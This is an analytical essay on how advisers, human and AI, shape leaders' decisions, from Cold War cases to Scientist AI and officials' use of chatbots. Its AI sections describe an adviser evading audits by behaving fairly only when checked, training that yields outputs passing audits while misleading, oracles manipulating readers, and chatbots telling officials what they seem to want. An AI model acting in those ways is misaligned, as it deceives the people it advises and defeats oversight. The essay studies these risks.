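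Destler also quotes Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, on a drawback of open debate. A president who chooses between advisers' recommendations is also choosing between the advisers, and he will hesitate to overrule a Cabinet officer who has staked his prestige on the answer. The president therefore listens more to an adviser who has to carry out the decision than to one who is merely right.

### Scowcroft as honest broker

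George gave the manager's job to the national security adviser, on condition that the adviser didn't also advise the president on policy, defend policy in public, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions. According to one hostile account, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, favoured sending troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965 while he was supposed to be keeping Johnson's options open. If so, he could hardly have done both jobs well.

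Brent Scowcroft, who held the post under Ford and the elder Bush, is the usual model of an honest broker, a gatekeeper who passes on every serious view fairly. But he didn't follow George's rules. In July 1989, weeks after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, he flew secretly to Beijing as Bush's envoy. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, he thought the National Security Council was too ready to accept the invasion. He and Bush agreed that he would open the next meeting by arguing that the United States couldn't tolerate it, because people would be less willing to disagree with the president if Bush spoke first.

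Scowcroft told these stories himself, in a memoir he wrote with Bush. But his colleagues generally trusted him to report their views accurately, even when he disagreed with them. They could also check whether he had. James Baker, the secretary of state, was an old friend of Bush's and could speak to him whenever he liked, so a broker who distorted Baker's position would soon have been caught. Scowcroft's honesty may have mattered a great deal, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of his colleagues' direct access to Bush.

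### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

A leader whose advisers all agree can ask one of them to argue the other side. This role is called devil's advocate, after the Catholic official who argued against making a candidate a saint.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed escalation in Vietnam in 1964 and 1965, and his colleagues began treating him as the house devil's advocate. James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the White House and the State Department, described the effect in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* Ball felt better for having spoken, the others felt they had given his side a hearing, and the escalation continued. Alexander George cites this as the "domestication" of dissent. Ball meant what he said, but the label let his colleagues hear it as a performance. Humphrey, who had no such role, was shut out of the discussions until he supported the escalation.

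Experiments support Thomson's suspicion. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported an experiment in which 201 managers and employees worked on a business decision in groups of three. In some groups all three people had independently preferred the same option, and in others one person disagreed. Some groups also had to use a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported what they already favoured, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than an assigned critic did. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had found in 2001 that a sincere dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions than someone playing the part did.

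An assigned critic may still be better than none. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. The experiments were short exercises, mostly with students, who had no careers to protect. In a real office, the assignment could give a nervous official permission to voice a real doubt, but the experiments didn't test this.

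### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders study the same secret evidence on Soviet forces as the agency's own analysts. The panel that became famous as Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet aims. Its members already believed the CIA was underestimating the danger.

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one. It also predicted about twice as many Backfire bombers by 1984 as the Soviet Union actually had. Newspapers reported the conclusions in December 1976, when Jimmy Carter had beaten Ford and was preparing to take office.

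The idea behind the exercise was reasonable, since the CIA had underestimated in the 1960s how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Another of the panels, on missile accuracy, caused much less controversy. But Bush didn't appoint a panel to argue that the CIA was too alarmist, whereas the judge in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model would have wanted a defence lawyer as well as a prosecutor. Team B had no private source of facts, and critics in Congress later complained that its members all came from one side of the debate. The public couldn't see the evidence and mostly learned that experts with secret information were more worried than the CIA.

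### Dismissal

A principal can get rid of an adviser if she notices a problem and has someone else to turn to. When Cardinal Mazarin, who had run France for Louis XIV, died in March 1661, Louis, then 22, announced that he would govern without a chief minister. His superintendent of finances, Nicolas Fouquet, kept accounts that few people could follow. According to a story that circulated later, Jean-Baptiste Colbert went through Fouquet's figures with the king in the evenings and showed him where they were false. Louis had Fouquet arrested that September.

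Colbert then took charge of the finances, so he had a strong motive to make Fouquet's accounts look bad. That motive was a danger to Louis but also an advantage, because Fouquet's friends would never have examined the accounts so closely. Louis could also replace Fouquet at once with someone who understood the books. The Tianqi Emperor had the same right to dismiss Wei Zhongxian, but he had nobody like Colbert to report the figures to him.

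Dismissal may also make the remaining advisers as reluctant to bring bad news as the intelligence analysts who feared retaliation, a risk that Louis's story leaves out.

### Crises in 152 countries

Single cases can't show whether such arrangements usually help. Jost compared national security institutions in 152 countries between 1946 and 2015 for his 2024 book *Bureaucracies at War*. He uses "institutions" to mean the rules for how diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers deal with the leader and with each other.

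He calls institutions "integrated" if these officials take part in the leader's deliberations and can see and challenge each other's information. In "siloed" institutions they report to the leader but can't check one another. In "fragmented" ones the leader mostly shuts them out. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025), a review of the book, mentions a rare fourth type, "dictatorial" institutions.

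Governments have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War. Jost found that those with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start a crisis and then fail. Mastro considers the biggest contribution of this statistical analysis to be its finding that institutional design predicts decision-making in a crisis better than regime type does.

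Giving different advisers access to a leader isn't enough to keep them in check. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had a committee where diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers could all brief him, but they had few ways to check each other's reports. He approved an operation to seize the Kargil heights in Kashmir, believing that other countries wouldn't react strongly, although Pakistani diplomats knew they would.

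Leaders choose their institutions, so a cautious leader might both consult widely and avoid foolish crises. Jost can partly address this problem because some comparisons involve the same leader under different types of institution. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) uses the same three types to study China, where Mao Zedong ruled under two of them.

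In spring 1962 Mao learned that Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, was planning to attack the mainland. In ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost describes how Mao consulted the Foreign Ministry and the army. The diplomats guessed that Chiang was acting without the United States, and they asked the Americans through China's ambassador in Warsaw. Kennedy personally approved a reassuring reply. Mao moved troops openly but didn't attack.

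By 1969 Mao had purged much of the foreign policy bureaucracy in the Cultural Revolution. He feared a Soviet attack and ordered an ambush on the border in March, expecting Moscow to back down. Instead, the Soviet Union escalated, opened a second front by August and made veiled nuclear threats that autumn. Jost says Soviet records contain no sign that Moscow had been planning to attack before the ambush. Chinese officials with doubts had kept quiet. Jost argues that officials in such a system spend their effort working out what the leader believes, then either confirm it or write something too bland to get them into trouble.

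Other things had changed between the two crises. In 1962 a famine in China gave Mao good reason to avoid a war, and in 1969 he faced a different enemy. Mastro adds that officials can be wrong, that leaders fit accurate reports into what they already believe, and that nobody has established which institutions work fastest in a crisis.

### Time and the will to listen

The safeguards that worked gave the decision-maker sources of information that were independent of each other and had different interests. Colbert checked the accounts himself and wanted Fouquet's job. Mao's diplomats in 1962 could ask the Americans a question that his generals couldn't. Qianlong's governors and Team B each lacked at least one of these qualities.

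The principal also has to listen, which takes time. George warned that crises put multiple advocacy under the most strain just when it is most needed. Haney cites research by William Newmann, who found that presidents take advice from fewer people as their time in office goes on and are likely to exclude people from the policies they themselves care about most.

Leaders may have good selfish reasons to limit the advice they hear. The officials who can best correct a leader can also embarrass her in public, block her plans or, in some countries, overthrow her. Jost argues that leaders who fear their officials knowingly accept worse information in return for safety. He counts Lyndon Johnson among them. Johnson distrusted the bureaucracy, wanted to protect his domestic programme and settled much of his Vietnam policy over lunch with a few advisers. Repeated war games had forecast that bombing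 wouldn't make North Vietnam give up the insurgency in the South, but Jost argues that the way Johnson took advice kept such information from reaching him effectively.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ball told Johnson much the same thing in person. By some accounts, Johnson asked his advisers for every option and they gave him only versions of bombing. George notes that, by other accounts, Johnson had already made clear he didn't intend to lose South Vietnam.

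## Does an AI need goals to gain an adviser's power?

Colbert checked Fouquet's accounts because he wanted Fouquet's job. Most safeguards that worked on human advisers also set one person's interests against another's. Some AI researchers hope to avoid the need for such rivalry by building a system that informs people but has no goals of its own. Their critics reply that its answers would still affect the world through the people who read them. A third group thinks people could lose control even if no AI sought it.

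### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. The institute was a small research group that worried about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Karnofsky's example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like it can change the settings or go another way.

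In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it has no aim that deceiving the user would serve. Karnofsky thought that even an AI with very general abilities could work this way, because almost all existing software did.

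*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea of tool AI to a discussion Karnofsky had in 2011 with the investor Jaan Tallinn. People were already writing about oracle AI, a system that can act only by answering questions. Karnofsky thought they were imagining a dangerous agent locked in a box, whereas a tool would have no goals.

### Answers that act through their readers

One of the works Karnofsky had in mind was *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Because people can act on its answers, an oracle with goals could pursue those goals by persuading its readers. It might even steer them towards easier questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict.

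If an oracle needs goals to be dangerous, this argument applies to a tool only if goals can appear without anyone putting them there. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes two ways a tool could go wrong. A powerful search might find a solution that satisfies the request but that nobody intended. The search might also become sophisticated enough to plan how to find an answer, much as an agent would. A participant in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, an online reading group on the book, objected that anyone can pause an ordinary problem-solving program and predict its next steps. This is true of such programs, but much less so of large neural networks, whose workings are hard to read.

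Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied that Karnofsky had made the display step sound too easy. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason was a search through an enormous number of possible continuations. An advanced tool would need a rule for picking an explanation short enough to read. If the rule favoured explanations that left the user with accurate expectations, the tool could pick a gloomy forecast that came true because the user gave up, and if it favoured good outcomes, the tool could pick a false explanation because believing it would help the user.

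Yudkowsky didn't say any particular failure was certain. His objection applies to systems that choose their words for the effect on the reader, which a route planner doesn't do. But developers now commonly train AI assistants on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers for their effect on the reader.

He also pointed out that no planner can examine every possible plan, so its proposals depend partly on which plans its method finds easily. An official who drafts a president's options has a similar influence, whether or not he favours any of them.

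### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, accepts much of the case against oracles. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues grant that an oracle's answers affect the world because users act on them, and that this would be worrying if the oracle had goals. They therefore propose a "Scientist AI" whose training is meant to keep goals from forming.

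"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" divides agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions available, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. The paper argues that a system needs all three to pose the dangers it describes. Its proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have very few available actions and no preferences. Given a question, it would return the probability that an answer is true, and it would keep no memory between questions.

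Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out two main requirements for the training. The first concerns the data. If a company has said that its product is safe, the system learns only that the company said so. It judges separately whether the product is safe, by weighing all the evidence. This should stop it from copying the motives of the people whose writing it learns from.

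The second requirement is that training must never reward or penalise the system for what happens after people read its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The system learns from a fixed set of data, though it can still forecast the effects of its own answers.

They also prove an upper limit on the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. They group all possible predictors by how far each falls short of the training target, find the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and multiply it by the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous in every group, and training raised the share at most a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

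Those figures are only an illustration. The argument that the real figures are small depends on the harm requiring a complicated plan. To carry out such a plan, a predictor would have to understate the danger on many questions in ways that fit together, and few predictors would do that by chance.

### Losing control without a rival

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose influence over governments and companies without any AI planning it. The paper argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces those people, governments and companies will have less reason to care what they want. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can more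 easily ignore them.

Advice is one part of this process. Politicians might still pass laws but rely on AI to tell them which ones to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. People who wanted to check the AI's reasoning might need more AI to do it. Anyone who insisted on slower human judgement would risk losing to competitors who didn't. People could lose influence this way without any AI having tried to take it.

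The comparison with oil states somewhat supports the part of the argument about taxes, but the rest is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. Most of the argument is also about AI that does people's work. If AI only informed politicians, the state would still need its taxpayers and soldiers. Weber's warning against inferring power from indispensability also applies. A government that couldn't work without AI would not necessarily be ruled by it.

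### A filter without goals

Aghion and Tirole's model helps to separate holding power from seeking it. In the model, an adviser's real authority depends on who is informed, while his wishes determine which project he recommends. An AI system with no wishes still needs some way to select what to show a principal, and that selection method could have the same effect as an adviser's wishes.

Suppose 100 reports about a neighbouring country's army reach a ministry each day, and an AI assistant picks ten for the minister. Of the 50 firmly worded reports, 30 warn of an attack and 20 say none is coming. Of the 50 that express doubt, 10 warn of an attack and 40 expect none, because it is hard to be sure that nothing will happen. Altogether, 40 of the 100 reports are warnings.

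| Reports the minister sees | Warnings among them, on average |
|---|---|
| Five firm, five doubtful | 4 |
| Eight firm, two doubtful | 5.2 |
| Ten firm | 6 |

A random selection of ten reports would contain, on average, five firm and five doubtful ones, and four of the ten would be warnings. But the assistant tends to pass over doubtful wording and usually picks eight firm reports and two doubtful ones, so the minister sees an average of 5.2 warnings a day. The difference is too small to notice on any one day, because random selections would vary by more than that. Over 20 working days, however, she reads about 104 warnings in 200 reports, when random selection would have given her about 80.

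If she plans to mobilise once more than half of the reports she sees in a month warn of an attack, she would almost certainly hold off if the reports were selected at random, but more likely than not mobilise if the assistant selected them. The ministry receives the same 2,000 reports either way, so her decision depends on how the assistant selects them.

Someone might object that this assistant has a goal. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier that artificially counts one class twice as heavily as another "does have a preference". By that standard, an assistant built to favour firm wording would have a preference too.

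But the tilt can also arise from accurate estimates. Suppose the assistant correctly estimates that each firm report has a 12% chance of being one the minister needs, and each doubtful report an 8% chance. She then needs about ten reports a day, four of them doubtful. If the assistant shows her the ten with the highest estimates, all ten will be firm, and on average six of them will be warnings. The tilt comes from the rule of showing the top ten, not from any bias in the estimates, and that rule may have seemed too obvious for anyone to question.

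Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI* that a system without goals has no reason to use its abilities "in any particular direction". That is true of this assistant, but its selections still lean in one direction.

Human advisers have also shaped what leaders were told without necessarily seeking a particular decision. The linguists who misread the Gulf of Tonkin intercept may have had no political aim, but their translation helped to convince officials that the attack had happened. In Schub's study, State and Defense officials told presidents about different subjects but did not consistently favour different decisions.

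### Is this only error?

A thermometer that reads two degrees too high also changes decisions, but nobody would say it has power over its owner. By Weber's definition of power, the assistant has none either, because it has no will to carry out. On this view, the assistant is a faulty instrument that the minister should get repaired.

This is a good reason not to blame the assistant, and repair may well be the right remedy. But the owner of the thermometer can look out of the window, while the minister has no other way to see what is in the 100 reports. She would depend on the assistant even if its selection were fair, because a change to the selection rule could still change what she decided. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), which models reliance that grows with use, likewise measures an adviser's power by how far it could influence people, whether or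 not it does.

Knowing that the assistant wants nothing may even make the minister less careful. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has less reason to check an adviser whose interests match her own. An adviser with no interests might seem to need even less checking, but the fault in this case has nothing to do with interests.

Other people can also use the assistant for their own purposes. An official who wants a war could learn that the assistant passes on firmly worded reports, and remove the doubts from his own. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) distinguishes bias that enters an AI adviser by accident from a manufacturer's deliberate attempt to steer users towards its own interests. The assistant might have no goals in either case, but in the second the manufacturer would have real authority over the minister's decisions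 and would know how to use it.

### What a purpose adds

Suppose an auditor compares a month of the assistant's selections with random ones, notices the tilt and orders the assistant to show five firm and five doubtful reports every day. If it still chooses at random within each group, the average returns to four warnings.

An adviser who wanted a war could obey the same order and show the minister ten warnings out of ten, five firm and five doubtful. Chance would produce such a selection about once in 125,000 days, so a week of them would be strong evidence that somebody was choosing on purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe the recognisable sign of intention as reliably producing a result that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never produce. A more careful adviser might therefore show only six warnings, since chance would produce at least that many on about 13% of days, and choose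 fairly whenever he expected an audit.

An adviser with a purpose can look for a way around each new check and hide what he is doing in the meantime. A faulty filter may repeat the same mistake for years, but it won't resist correction. The Gulf of Tonkin affair seems to have involved both kinds of problem. The mistranslation may have been an honest error, but it went uncorrected for decades partly because people left contrary intercepts out of the official chronology. Hanyok believes they did this because they wanted to back the Navy.

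The difference is smaller if developers keep retraining a system on how people respond to it. If they rewarded the assistant whenever the minister was satisfied and the auditor found nothing wrong, training could produce selections that pleased the minister and passed the audit but still misled her. The system would adapt to countermeasures even though nobody gave it the goal of misleading anyone. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this.

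People can also resist correcting the system. If ministries that check their assistants act more slowly than those that don't, officials may have good reasons to stop checking. Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of pressure to make human control hard to recover. The filter example doesn't show that it would, since one competent auditor could correct the assistant.

### What "non-agentic" can promise

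If LawZero's approach works, it would remove the incentives that come with having a purpose. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the benefit as a predictor with no incentive to manipulate people, conceal information or acquire influence. Such a system would be a large improvement on most human advisers in the historical record. A principal could expect her checks to keep working, because the system would not be trying to get round them.

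The promise covers less than a minister might assume. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, and the safety of larger systems that act with the predictor's help. Their argument that dangerous predictors are rare is most convincing for harms that require many errors to fit together. A bias towards firm wording requires only one simple flaw, repeated every day, so there is less reason to expect it to be rare.

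The minister could avoid the filter by asking a Scientist AI how likely an attack is, given all 100 reports. It would be well suited to this question because it would treat each report as evidence of what its author believed. But she would have to know what to ask. LawZero's design also includes a generator, which suggests hypotheses and directs attention to what seems relevant. The neutral predictor evaluates the generator's proposals, but Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator itself to be neutral. The predictor might rate each of ten reports as true without indicating that together they mislead, unless someone also asked it about the effect of showing those ten.

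The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* similarly promises that such a system won't lie, though it may withhold knowledge. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor doesn't lie either, but he still influences the judge's decision by choosing what to investigate.

Even if an AI answers honestly and completely, more than one answer may be accurate. Suppose a bank would have a 5% chance of collapse if an AI announced 5%, but a 95% chance if it announced 95%, because that announcement would start a run. Either forecast would be accurate if announced. An AI without goals has no reason to prefer either, but something still has to determine which one the public hears. In the 2026 design, the software around the predictor chooses between them using explicit criteria that people can audit. Whoever writes those criteria therefore has some power over what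 happens to the bank.

LawZero may also build AI that acts as well as answers questions. Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio, writes that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that people want agents. Bengio now believes he can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be so sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter. A minister who used such an agent would depend on it to act as well as to inform her, so she would lose the safeguard of having to carry out every decision herself.

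## How far do officials already depend on AI advice?

Ministers and officials already consult ordinary chatbots. Some have said so in public, and one British minister's department had to release the questions he had asked. In other cases, people have inferred an AI's influence from how a finished policy looked. Researchers have measured how chatbots answer political questions and how far ordinary users defer to them, but it is much harder to find out how a chatbot's advice affected a government's decision.

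### A second opinion

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he quite often used ChatGPT and a French chatbot, LeChat, for a second opinion. He gave examples of what he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Critics replied that voters had elected him and not ChatGPT. Technology experts worried about decisions based on wrong answers and about sensitive information reaching American servers. His press secretary said that nothing security-sensitive went in and that the chatbot was more of a sounding board, as Min reports in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*

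These are sensible questions, and the second makes the chatbot a devil's advocate. But Kristersson said his colleagues also used AI in their daily work, so the first opinion may sometimes have come from a similar system. Bush ran the same risk in 2002 if he asked Cheney about a memo that Cheney's own lawyer had written. In Min's account, neither Kristersson nor his critics pointed to a decision that a chatbot had changed.

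In *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, Tavares (2025) quotes a Swedish columnist's complaint that chatbots tend to write what the user seems to want. Tavares, who runs a company that sells a purpose-built system, argues that governments need such systems instead.

After a freedom of information request by *New Scientist*, the British government published seven prompts that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had typed into ChatGPT. He asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The last question bore directly on his job, and an answer that gave regulation as the reason would suggest a different policy from one that gave a lack of skills. The prompts don't show what he did with the answer. The government refused later requests for broader lists as "vexatious", according to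 *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, published in April 2026 by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaigning group based in Germany and Switzerland.

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has described the heaviest use of any of these politicians. He told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. He dictates unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, thinks about the result and tries again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts only formal business, but a minister's thoughts about his work are hard to separate from his role. The extra ideas matter most here because adding options to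 a list gives some influence over the choice, as it did for the drafters of Nixon's decision papers. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has also said that he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by what it offered, down to specific wording.

### Humphrey

In January 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants jokingly named after Sir Humphrey Appleby, the senior official in the BBC comedy *Yes Minister*. Sir Humphrey manages his minister through paperwork, delay and careful phrasing while insisting that the minister decides. Several of the tools do work that gives human officials influence. Consult sorts the public's responses to a proposal into themes. Minute writes up meetings, a job that gives the cabinet secretary some discretion in interpreting vague conclusions. Parlex searches past debates to help officials predict how Parliament will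 react.

Redbox, another of the tools, summarised documents and could set out material as a Cabinet note. In summer 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week. That averages about five each, which suggests that most used it lightly or a few used it heavily. By October the government was winding it down, largely because Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments. The Cabinet Office chose Google's Gemini to replace it, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants. Officials could switch, so they evidently didn't depend on Redbox itself. They may still come to depend on having some such tool, and the companies that supply the new ones have more say over how the tools select and summarise material.

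### Intelligence written or sorted by machine

A counterintelligence analyst who writes as William Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service (in *AI and expertise*). Intelligence services are now passing some of that work to AI.

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. It had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. He also described AI "coworkers" that would sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to review. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he promised that this AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but said it would help draft key judgements, the conclusions at the front of a report. A busy president may read little else. Analysts can reject a bad draft,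 but they are less likely to notice a report that the AI never showed them.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggests that the CIA's report may be the first that any intelligence service has produced without human involvement. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had already described something similar in June 2025. His agency had adopted a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT", for products sent out without "human hands" being involved (Breaking Defense). The public doesn't know what the CIA's report was about, who read it or whether anyone acted on it.

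More recent statements point to wider use. CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke on 30 June of the agency's "widespread adoption of AI", but said that "only people can decide which path to follow" (Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* explains that the CIA's OSIRIS tool already summarises large amounts of publicly available material and answers analysts' questions about it. In September the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI would let analysts finish tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The Pentagon's own AI service had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.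 In these statements, officials are describing their own programmes, which they have reason to make sound both advanced and safe. The number of users also doesn't measure how often people follow the AI's advice.

Ellis worried about a different kind of dependence, on a single supplier. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to lift its ban on using its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's models. Without naming Anthropic, Ellis said the CIA couldn't let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI, and that it wanted several suppliers.

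### One question, two politicians

AlgorithmWatch also tested what chatbots tell officials. It had almost no real prompts, so it wrote the kind of prompts that official guidance recommends, often with details of who the answer was for. It then changed those details and compared the answers.

In one test, an imaginary policy analyst asked a model for replies to two emails about regulating AI, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and one from the office of Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported and said they wanted to acknowledge uncertainty. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and to Merz's that it favoured caution about sweeping regulation. It gave its confidence as "medium" in both replies.

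The tilt was therefore towards the reader rather than towards one party. If a model always concludes that the evidence supports the reader's opinion, its conclusion contains no information about the evidence. A minister who received that conclusion in a briefing might mistake her own opinion for independent confirmation, and the official who typed her name might not know that it had affected the answer.

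AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* says that changing details such as a minister's name sometimes reversed the answer. But the published emails differ in more than the name. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, Merz's wrote that it was worried about the burden on business, and the model was prompted to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. A cleaner test would swap the names and keep everything else the same.

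The group's other published example comes closer to that. The group asked a model to rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1 and changed only the stated source. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to an economics institute at ETH Zurich and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model gave it a lower score because the foundation would normally argue the opposite. Many people would give it a higher one, since an argument that persuades its usual opponents may be strong. The unlikely source gave some reason to suspect that the quotation was fake, but the model was supposed to rate the argument, which was the same in both cases.

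These tests show that such reversals can happen, but not how often. AlgorithmWatch, which is now drafting guidelines for officials, calls its work small-scale and preliminary. Similar changes sometimes caused no reversal, and in some cases the chatbot pointed out that the question assumed its own answer. Other AI models did much of the assessing, and people checked some of the answers. No officials took part, so the tests can't show whether a slanted answer would have changed an official's mind.

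### The tariff formula

The best-known claim that AI shaped a major policy is an inference. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that varied widely between countries, and observers soon worked out how most of them had been calculated. Each was half of the American trade deficit in goods with a country divided by American imports from that country. With Indonesia the deficit was about $17.9 billion and imports were about $28 billion, which gives 64% and a tariff of 32%. People found that several chatbots suggested much the same formula when asked how to "solve" trade deficits, along with warnings that it was extremely simplistic.

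The claim that officials got the formula from a chatbot depends on this resemblance. AlgorithmWatch repeats it as an extreme example but concedes that it is "unprovable". The resemblance is weak evidence, because an official who wanted tariffs to rise with the deficit, and had only trade figures, could easily have thought of the same division. Chatbots also learn from the same economic writing that officials read. A saved prompt, an early draft or a witness would be much more convincing.

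Trump had complained about trade deficits for decades and would probably have imposed tariffs without a chatbot's help. If a chatbot did supply the formula, it would have influenced the rates, which mattered a great deal to Indonesia, but not the decision to impose tariffs.

### What ordinary users hand over

Much better data exist on ordinary users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they did the study. Raymond Douglas, who also worked on it, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

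The researchers looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. A small AI model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Handing one significant decision to the AI might count as moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life as severe. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

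Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, but in less than 1% of those on software.

Most of this measures a risk of harm. To detect actual harm, the researchers looked for people who acted on a false belief or regretted what they had done. They found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that people had acted in ways inconsistent with their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since many people would never return to report a regret.

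In the riskier conversations, users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves and seldom objected to what they got. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they rated those with moderate or severe risk more favorably than average. So a minister's satisfaction with her chatbot would be poor evidence that it was serving her well. The share of risky conversations in that set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

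The study counted conversations, not decisions, and couldn't show whether someone later asked a friend or a doctor. Its figures therefore can't measure an official's reliance, meaning the share of decisions that follow the advice without an independent check. Unlike many of the most dependent users, officials have colleagues who may object. But their work often involves value-laden questions about society, and risky conversations were several times as common on those questions as on software.

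### Choosing an adviser

People don't always want an adviser who agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation, with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

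Participants picked the third adviser 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative if it appeals to what they care about. The preference is modest, though. The first two advisers recommended the favoured option, and participants picked them 60% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from random choice. The questionnaire also didn't record what participants wanted to do in each dilemma. Someone who values friendship above achievement might still want to skip the party, and so welcome the "opposite" advice.

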